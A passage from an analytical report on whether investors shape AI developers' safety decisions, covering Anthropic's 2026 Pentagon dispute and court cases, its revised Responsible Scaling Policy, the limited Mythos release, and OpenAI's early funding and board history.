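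Limited partners could instead tell a manager that they won't blame it for a fall in value that follows a refusal on safety grounds. The Centre doesn't propose this, but it would reduce return pressure at its source, and the manager wouldn't need any power over the developer. Pension trustees would have to justify the possible loss to their members. Avoiding a company can cost members a lot of money, as investors who stayed out of Anthropic in 2024 have found, so the Centre is too confident when it says, "There is no conflict between fiduciary duty and responsible investment."

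Kubzansky has a different plan for increasing investors' influence. In spring 2026, as he prepared to leave Omidyar Network, he said he would create a network of impact investors and an affiliated fund, previously code-named Project Alexandria. The network is meant to help its members deal with AI companies and the officials who regulate them. The fund would invest in products such as tools for auditing algorithms and detecting deepfakes. A few million dollars can matter far more to a start-up making such products than to Anthropic. The network could also let foundations prepare their approvals before an opportunity arises. Doing so might have kept some of them from missing the FTX auction.

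His plan relies partly on public rules, which would apply to every developer, including those with no friendly shareholders. Omidyar Network's new head, Michele Jawando, also thinks that a small group of corporations shouldn't decide the limits on such powerful tools, according to Fine Day Radio's *Civil rights attorney takes helm of eBay founder's AI philanthropy group*.

### Lending a good name

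A respected foundation can make a company look more responsible just by owning its shares. Andrea Armeni of New York University, whom Resner and Negrón interviewed, called the foundations' presence among Anthropic's shareholders an important signal. Employees, customers and regulators can see it whether or not Anthropic takes the foundations' advice. The foundations knew this could become "impact washing", in which an investor's reputation hides a company's failure to follow its stated values. All three said they were prepared to sell if that happened.

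If the foundations sold their shares, the sale itself wouldn't hurt Anthropic. Their 2.5 million shares are about 0.2% of the 1.127 billion sold in the public offering, so selling them would hardly affect the share price. Publicly explaining why they sold could do more damage, especially if journalists and Anthropic's employees took the explanation seriously. The effectiveness of their threat to sell therefore depends on their willingness to criticize a company that has made them a great deal of money.

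A threat to sell also depends on knowing when the company has failed. Shortly before the final deadline in a contract dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic relaxed its policy on how safe a model must be before release. Omidyar Network and Nathan Cummings publicly supported the company in the dispute, and neither announced that it was selling. They may have judged, reasonably, that resisting the government mattered more than the policy change. But investors who decide case by case can nearly always find a reason to stay. A foundation could make its threat more credible by publishing, when it buys the shares, a short list of actions that would lead it to sell. Anthropic might then be less willing to talk to the foundation in private, which is most of what such a small stake can offer.

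## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, and in response the government told its agencies and contractors to stop dealing with the company. The dispute is the closest thing to a direct test of whether investors affect such a refusal. Court records and reporters' interviews show what Anthropic risked, its stated reasons, and how some of its shareholders reacted.

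### The contract and the two restrictions

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own lawsuits. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage terms for military work allowed some uses that were off limits to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

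Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans. It couldn't see what military users asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the department had already installed. The department had accepted the restrictions without treating them as a security problem, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force.

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic conceded most points but kept the two bans.

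Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. The emails became public on June 30, 2026, in one of the lawsuits. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." He told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use.

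Michael later described the talks less favorably in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to the military operation.

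### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

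The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that Claude is essential to it. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quoted a defense official who said the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now." At the time, Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work.

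Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

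OpenAI agreed the same day to provide the Pentagon with AI for classified work. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the department already reflected these principles in law and policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater." He apologized for the memo's tone within a week, according to *Anthropic’s investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (Oreskovic, 2026). If OpenAI's ban on surveillance goes no further than existing law, it doesn't address Amodei's worry about surveillance that the law permits.

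The break was less complete than the announcements suggested. American forces used Claude against Iran hours after Hegseth's statement, according to ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha*. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

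Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. It challenged the first designation in California. Hegseth had made that designation under a 2010 provision on the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the second designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 procurement law, in the federal appeals court in Washington.

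In California, Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on March 26 and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had cited. By the August ruling, the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with models already in military use. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's friendly email were hard to reconcile with any real fear of sabotage. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

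The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. In April they refused to pause the second designation. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the law.

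The judges disagreed about what makes a supplier risky. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at an earlier hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted. Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box." Lin reasoned that unpredictability couldn't justify singling out Anthropic, because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it. In her view, the law's history concerned hostile states, and Anthropic was a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

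For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider punishment. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

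The Pentagon has been moving off Anthropic's models without waiting for the result of the case. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had already moved, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### What did the refusal put at risk?

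Anthropic's revenue and valuation are enough for a rough estimate of the contract's value to shareholders. DIGITIMES Asia's *Inside the strategy of Anthropic's CFO as AI spending surges* reports that the company raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Its annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) was about $14 billion that month, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Investors were therefore paying about $27 for each dollar of annual revenue.

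At that price, $200 million of revenue is equivalent to about $5.4 billion of value, or 1.4% of the company. This overstates the loss, because $200 million was the most Anthropic could earn over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly.

| Revenue lost per year | Share of $14 billion | Matching share of the $380 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the contract's maximum, spread over two years) | 0.7% | $2.7 billion |
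| $200 million (the whole maximum in one year) | 1.4% | $5.4 billion |
| $3 billion (a hypothetical loss from the designation) | 21% | $81 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was also growing so fast that the estimate was out of date within weeks. By early March revenue was running at about $19 billion a year, which would lower the estimate from $5.4 billion to $4 billion. The method assumes that investors valued Pentagon revenue the same as any other revenue, although military work might have led to much larger contracts later.

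The designation threatened far more. Anthropic told the California court that, in full force, the designation would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it needed to show serious harm, but the government offered no evidence against its figures.

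The $3 billion in the table is only an example of "multiple billions," but it shows why investors might care little about the contract and a great deal about the designation. A fund with 1% of Anthropic would lose about $54 million if Anthropic lost the whole $200 million in one year, and $814 million if Anthropic lost $3 billion of revenue.

Amodei had heard the threat two days before he refused, so he knew that refusing could cost Anthropic more than a small contract, though the larger loss was much less certain. If he saw a 10% chance of losing $3 billion a year, the expected loss was $300 million a year, three times the contract's yearly maximum. He may have thought the chance was lower, because the Pentagon needed Claude and the legal basis for a designation looked weak.

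### What the investors did

Investors' reported efforts came after the refusal. Reuters reported on March 4 that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in contact with Anthropic's executives and were discussing possible solutions with other shareholders. Some investors were also calling people they knew in the Trump administration. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban on all Pentagon contractors using Claude.

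Investors told Anthropic that they still supported it, but some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonized officials when he should have cultivated them. One person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem." Others thought that he could no longer give in without alienating employees and the many consumers who had taken up Claude because of his stance. Those risks gave even shareholders who cared only about money reasons to want Anthropic to hold firm.

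Amazon had billions of dollars in Anthropic and much other business to protect. According to Albergotti, Anthropic came up when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth, and Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. The account comes from two people briefed on the meeting, and Amazon did not comment. Amazon did object through the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that also includes Nvidia and OpenAI. The group wrote to Hegseth, without naming Anthropic, that it was concerned about using such a designation in a procurement dispute.

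Investors' public silence is hard to interpret. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, so a quiet shareholder may have been doing what the company wanted. But Microsoft, a strategic investor that had joined the February round, submitted its own *Proposed Amicus Brief* (2026) to the California court the day after Anthropic sued.

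A later episode suggests that a strategic investor can add to a government's pressure on a developer. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two newest models. GeekWire, a technology news site, relayed reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy was among the executives who had spoken to senior officials before the order about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models. He may have been right about the risks, but Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and the reports suggest that such shareholders may not protect a developer from the government.

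The six smaller investors Mathews interviewed, out of roughly 270, held views ranging from approval to open disagreement. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds had reservations about the company's stance but expected little damage from losing "really just one contract." Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital published an essay in Italian that called Amodei "a kind of champion of ethics in the AI era." Mathews noted that Anthropic has many European investors, who tend to have less sympathy for the Pentagon. One of the six had recently sold their stake.

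The foundations with small stakes in Anthropic praised its refusal. Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network told ImpactAlpha that keeping its position under such pressure was "our investment thesis in action." Rey Ramsey of the Nathan Cummings Foundation said, "We stand by the company," even though Anthropic had recently relaxed its release policy.

Both organizations also supported Anthropic in the Washington appeal. Norton Law (2026), a firm that filed a brief there in April for a group of "values-led investors," summarized the group's argument. The investors argued that they choose companies partly for their principles, so a government that punishes a company for its principles also interferes with their freedom of association. Shareholders can make this argument without any votes, but only those who invest for reasons beyond profit can make it convincingly. Two of the three judges upheld the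 designation.

### The next funding round

After the refusal, Anthropic raised $65 billion in May from investors who valued the existing business at $900 billion, which suggests they did not think the refusal had badly damaged the company. The valuation had risen by $520 billion since February, almost a hundred times the $5.4 billion estimated for the contract.

In March, Iconiq had been looking for a way out of the Pentagon dispute. Iconiq's Matt Jacobson, who has led several of Anthropic's funding rounds, told Semafor that week in May that growth had so far exceeded expectations that his firm had wondered how Anthropic would find enough computing power.

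But it is hard to tell from the round how much the refusal cost Anthropic. If the dispute had lowered the company's value by 5%, investors would have valued it at about $947 billion without the dispute, and no outsider could have detected the difference during such rapid growth. Lin's injunction was also protecting the company by then. When the government argued that the higher valuation showed Anthropic had suffered no lasting harm, she answered that the valuation reflected the injunction. Her answer seems right for the government-wide ban and the boycott, but the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout.

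The more modest conclusion is that the refusal and partial blacklisting didn't drive away conventional investors. Investors bought again when Anthropic listed in November, two months after it lost in the appeals court.

### Why could Anthropic refuse?

The founders' convictions and control best explain the decision. The two bans were years old, Amodei handled the negotiations himself, and the company told the court that giving up its essential limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." No investor could overrule him, because only one outside investor sat on the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect most of the directors.

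Founders who control their company can refuse the Pentagon's terms more easily, but they must also be willing to do so. Google's founders can outvote every other shareholder, yet the company agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose.

The contract's small size made the choice easier. A developer that earned a third of its revenue from the military would have had to consider layoffs or an emergency funding round, and its investors would probably have intervened before the deadline. But size alone can't explain why Anthropic held out after Hegseth threatened its other customers. The company must also have acted out of conviction, or been confident that the threat would fail.

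Public goodwill probably offset some of the loss. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic had more sign-ups on the Monday after the refusal than on any previous day. Businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue, so other customers supplied roughly $2.8 billion a year at the February rate. Increasing that amount by less than 4% would have replaced the contract's $100 million a year. Alison Taylor of New York University, quoted by ImpactAlpha, thought that Amodei understood the long-term commercial value of being more trustworthy than his competitors. If so, the refusal was partly good business. But nobody could have counted on the surge, and new app users don't replace any defense contractors that Anthropic lost as customers.

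Anthropic also had plenty of cash, having just raised $30 billion in a round led by GIC and the investment firm Coatue. Newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, so some of these investors probably knew about it. The money came with no requirement to put safety first, but it meant that Anthropic didn't have to ask anyone for funds in the week of the ultimatum. Ordinary investors had given it the financial independence that supporters of mission-aligned investing hope friendly capital will provide.

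The evidence is weakest for the influence of mission-aligned investors. No published account describes them shaping the decision, and the three foundations together owned around 0.02% of the company. Anthropic would almost certainly have made the same choice if ordinary investors had held every share in February 2026. The early backers' patience in 2021 may have helped put the founders in a position to make that choice, but nobody can measure that contribution from the events of 2026.

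None of this refutes the general argument for mission-aligned capital, which implies that such capital matters little when founders can afford to refuse without help, as Anthropic's could. The dispute might have tested that argument if Lin had ruled the other way, customers had left, and the company had needed to raise money at a lower share price. If ordinary investors had then offered only 90 cents for each dollar of shares, a mission-aligned group that bought the whole $65 billion round at full price would have given up $6.5 billion, far more than the few million dollars the three foundations had invested between them.

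### Should a company get to decide?

The refusal counts in favor of Anthropic's owners only if it was a good decision, and many people think it wasn't Anthropic's to make. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

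Their language was abusive, but their objection is serious. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can remove Amodei. Officers also have to plan around the tools they are given, and they may reasonably dislike depending on a supplier whose conditions reflect its own view of ethics.

The objection is even stronger against shareholders. The investors in Anthropic's February round included Singapore's state fund GIC and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. If shareholders could decide which military uses Anthropic allows, foreign states would gain some influence over American defense. A philanthropist whose money supports a refusal has no more public mandate than a fund that opposes one. Supporters of mission-aligned investing tend to overlook this because they expect to agree with the investors.

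Anthropic's best reply is that declining to sell something differs from forbidding its use. The department could still choose another supplier, Amodei offered to help it switch, and OpenAI signed an agreement within a day of his refusal. This reply is weakest when the government has no substitute. Claude had no substitute for classified work in February, so a refusal would have worked like a veto for a while, but by September the Pentagon had moved nearly all of that work elsewhere. This quick switch also limits what the refusal achieved, because the military soon had other models, possibly under looser terms.

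Amodei's two restrictions also need separate defenses. He doubted the reliability of autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer knows more than its customers about how its product fails. But deciding how much unreliability is acceptable in a war is partly a political judgment. On surveillance, he argued that the law hadn't caught up with the technology. Congress is the proper body to fix that, and legislators who disagree with the company can pass a law, but a company that declines to help in the meantime isn't overriding any law.

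The government has since addressed part of its complaint with a general rule. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. Such a rule protects officers from a supplier that changes its mind during an operation, without requiring anyone to sell.

The supply-chain designation goes much further because it penalizes the refusal itself. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, the next developer that considers refusing will risk losing its defense-contractor customers as well as the contract. Shareholders who could accept losing one contract would then have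 a strong reason to object before the company refuses.

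## Do developers hold back risky models, and do investors matter when they do?

Anthropic directly lost one small contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Holding back a new model can cost a developer far more, because it delays sales to every customer and gives rivals time to win them. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 and its Mythos model in April 2026. Six weeks before the Mythos decision, it loosened its promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind. Its shareholders changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026, so comparing these decisions is a rough test of whether owners affect restraint.

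### Two chatbots that waited for ChatGPT

Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not launch Claude until March 2023. According to NDTV, Amodei said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast that releasing it early could have pressured other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the delay "very commercially expensive."

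Nobody can say how much holding back the early version of its model cost Anthropic, because the company had no product on sale and outsiders don't know how close that version was to being ready. Amodei also has a reason to tell the story, since it reflects well on both his technology and his principles. But ChatGPT's success suggests that being first was worth a lot.

This case fits the argument for mission-aligned investors better than any other. Anthropic's main outside shareholders in 2022 were wealthy individuals such as Tallinn, along with FTX, which held non-voting shares. Spark Capital did not get its board seat until May 2023. A venture fund with a director on the board might have pressed for an earlier launch. However, no investor is on record as asking for or objecting to the delay, and Amodei's explanation is about competitors.

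*Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) compares the decision to release or hold back a model to the game theory problem of the same name. Suppose two developers each have a chatbot ready. If both wait, each gets a result worth 3, counting both profit and safety. If both release, each gets 1. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and end up worse off than if both had waited.

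An investor who gives one developer slightly more than 1 for waiting can change that developer's choice, but the other developer still releases and the race starts. Roughly the same thing happened in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Anthropic then had much less reason to keep Claude back.

Google made a similar choice under very different owners. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not open it to the general public. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that Google had to be more cautious than a start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Google still announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and began letting the public use it on March 21, a week after Anthropic launched Claude.

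Google had clear commercial reasons to delay releasing a chatbot. It earned most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could have reduced those sales. Waiting therefore protected Google's income until ChatGPT threatened to take its users, and Google then released its own chatbot. Its founders controlled the shareholder vote throughout, so a change in control does not explain the release.

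### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules about which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

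Anthropic had already weakened this position before 2026. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, made this idea central. Anthropic now lists safeguards that it thinks the whole industry needs, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

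| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary safeguards or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| If competitors take more risk | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the danger and press for regulation | No promise to delay |
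| Preparing for a pause | Manage plans and finances to support one | Warn people inside the company that one may happen | No provision |

Both situations in the last column involve models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The company kept its existing safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

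Anthropic gave up no income by making this change, and it removed a promise that might have cost it a great deal later. Under the 2023 policy, customers would have kept their existing models during a pause, so the company would mainly have lost growth. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $30 billion by early April, after rising 58% in March. That rise added about $11 billion a year, roughly 110 times the most the Pentagon contract could have brought in annually. A pause in training would not have prevented all of this growth, since much of it came from models already on sale, but a long one could easily have cost billions.

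Anthropic (2026) said it made the revision because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

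Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, gave his own views in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders thought their models could well reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect was similar. He thought either would be a mistake while other developers continued. He wanted as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain," and believed very burdensome rules would provoke a backlash against safety work.

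Karnofsky also wrote that the old policy put "distortive pressures" on risk assessment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. This is some of the clearest available evidence that commercial pressure can affect safety decisions inside a developer, even when no investor says anything.

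Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody expects it to follow. They suggest Anthropic could still have made less demanding promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and shareholders have no formal role. Anthropic published the revision on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year, so the Pentagon dispute probably didn't cause it. No investor is on record as asking for the change or opposing it.

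More mission-aligned shareholders might not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the promise either. Karnofsky had co-founded Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, so he came from the same circle as Anthropic's early backers. Tallinn, too, sees little point in one developer slowing down alone. An investor can care about safety and still agree with Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise. To keep it, the company would have needed investors who favored a unilateral pause and were willing to pay for one.

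### The limited release of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. A criminal could use the same skill to break into systems, so the company gave only selected organizations access. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities."

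Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict the model. The new scaling policy did not require them to, according to a passage of the system card quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. Six weeks earlier, they had loosened the rules that might have required the restriction.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations could use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It priced Mythos at $25 per million input tokens (the chunks of text sent to the model) and $125 per million output tokens. Nolan estimated this could be about five times the price of Opus, the company's previous top model.

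So Anthropic was giving up sales to the public while building a business with some of the world's largest companies. Paulo Shakarian of Syracuse University told Nolan that the approach would appeal to corporate security chiefs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all investors in Anthropic, were among the launch partners, and customers with access could use the model through the three companies' cloud services. These investors had little reason to complain about a restriction that gave them early access.

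Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse, but thought the company probably lacked the computing power for a general release anyway. If he was right, the delay cost much less than it seemed to. Suppose a general release would have earned $900 million over nine weeks, but would have used chips that were earning $700 million by running older models. The net loss would have been $200 million, and new business from the partners could have covered some or all of it. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to calculate the actual loss.

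The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has extra safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). These block risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and usually pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. The company had filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier. There is no evidence that the planned listing determined the release date, though a successful new product would help the listing.

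Anthropic's restriction on the most dangerous skills has lasted eight months so far, while the broader one ended after nine weeks. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same division for the next version, in which Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards. By then Anthropic had offered access to about 150 more organizations and cut the price to $8 and $40, about a third of what it charged in April.

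Tallinn, the only early backer on record about the Mythos delay, welcomed it but claimed no direct part in it. Amazon's chief executive may have encouraged restraint later by reportedly warning officials before the June suspension, but that pressure came from outside the company.

### Shareholders or competitors?

If mission-aligned shareholders were the main cause of restraint, Anthropic should have become less careful as ordinary investors bought more of it. The 2022 delay and the loosened policy of February 2026 fit that prediction. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April does not, because its shareholders were almost the same as in February.

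| Decision | Main owners | Position against competitors | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot, 2021–2023 | Founders with most votes, ordinary shareholders | Ahead, then under threat from ChatGPT | Low at first, then high |
| Claude, 2022–2023 | Founders, safety-minded individuals, FTX | No similar public product until ChatGPT | Unknown, probably high |
| Promise to pause, February 2026 | Founders, staff, strategic and venture investors | Close competitors | Potentially years of lost growth |
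| Mythos, April 2026 | Almost the same as in February | Ahead, by Anthropic's own tests | A short delay, partly offset by sales and goodwill |

A developer's lead and what it would lose by waiting explain these decisions better. Anthropic and Google held back their chatbots while no competitor had a popular one, then released them within four months of ChatGPT's release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos when it was ahead and could still sell the model to large customers. It dropped the promise that could have required a long pause while competitors caught up. Its current policy makes this principle explicit, since one of its two promises to delay applies only while Anthropic is ahead.

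As well as competition, having leaders who cared about the risks probably made a difference, because a developer with a lead could use it to make as much money as possible. Patient shareholders may also have privately made the 2022 delay easier.

These are only four decisions, three of them at one company, and there is no control group. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done in 2022 if venture funds had owned the same shares. The sample is also skewed because developers have good reason to publicize holding back a model but usually keep quiet about their doubts when they release one anyway.

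## What happened at OpenAI when directors with no stake overruled its backers?

In November 2023, four directors of the charity that governed OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting its largest investor. Three of the four owned no shares in the business, whereas Anthropic's leaders owned large stakes in their company when they held back Claude and Mythos. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

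OpenAI is also the extreme case of mission-aligned funding, because its first backers were donors who expected no money back.

### Why donations fell short

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk pledged $1 billion but gave about $38 million, according to a report from the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, relayed in *Musk v. Altman* (Chaedrol's Washington Horizon, 2026).

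In August 2017 OpenAI's software beat an elite human player at a video game. Sutskever told the jury that the win persuaded the founders they would "need a big computer" to go further. According to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, he also testified that Musk accepted a for-profit company but insisted on control and most of the economic interest. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a plan to give Musk four board seats and the other three founders one each. Musk told jurors that he had expected new investment to dilute his majority quickly. The other founders refused, and Musk stopped giving money and left the board in 2018.

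Musk had no outside backers to repay, yet he asked for more control than most venture funds would. Relying on one rich donor meant that a quarrel could end the funding. Even his full pledge would only have matched Microsoft's first investment, in 2019. Sutskever testified that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

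### A $30 million grant and a board seat

Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, obtained a seat on OpenAI's board for much less than Musk had pledged. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would take the seat and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership in response. Altman reportedly treated the board seat as a friendly invitation and would have accepted a refusal, so the grant may not have secured the seat.

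Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was four times what the three foundations later paid for their Anthropic shares, and it came with a board seat and a vote, which the foundations never had. But Open Philanthropy owned nothing that entitled it to keep the seat. Karnofsky, who held it, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher. He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and later voted to dismiss Altman.

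Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities." Nobody outside the company can identify a decision that Karnofsky clearly changed, though he may have changed his colleagues' minds in ways that left no record.

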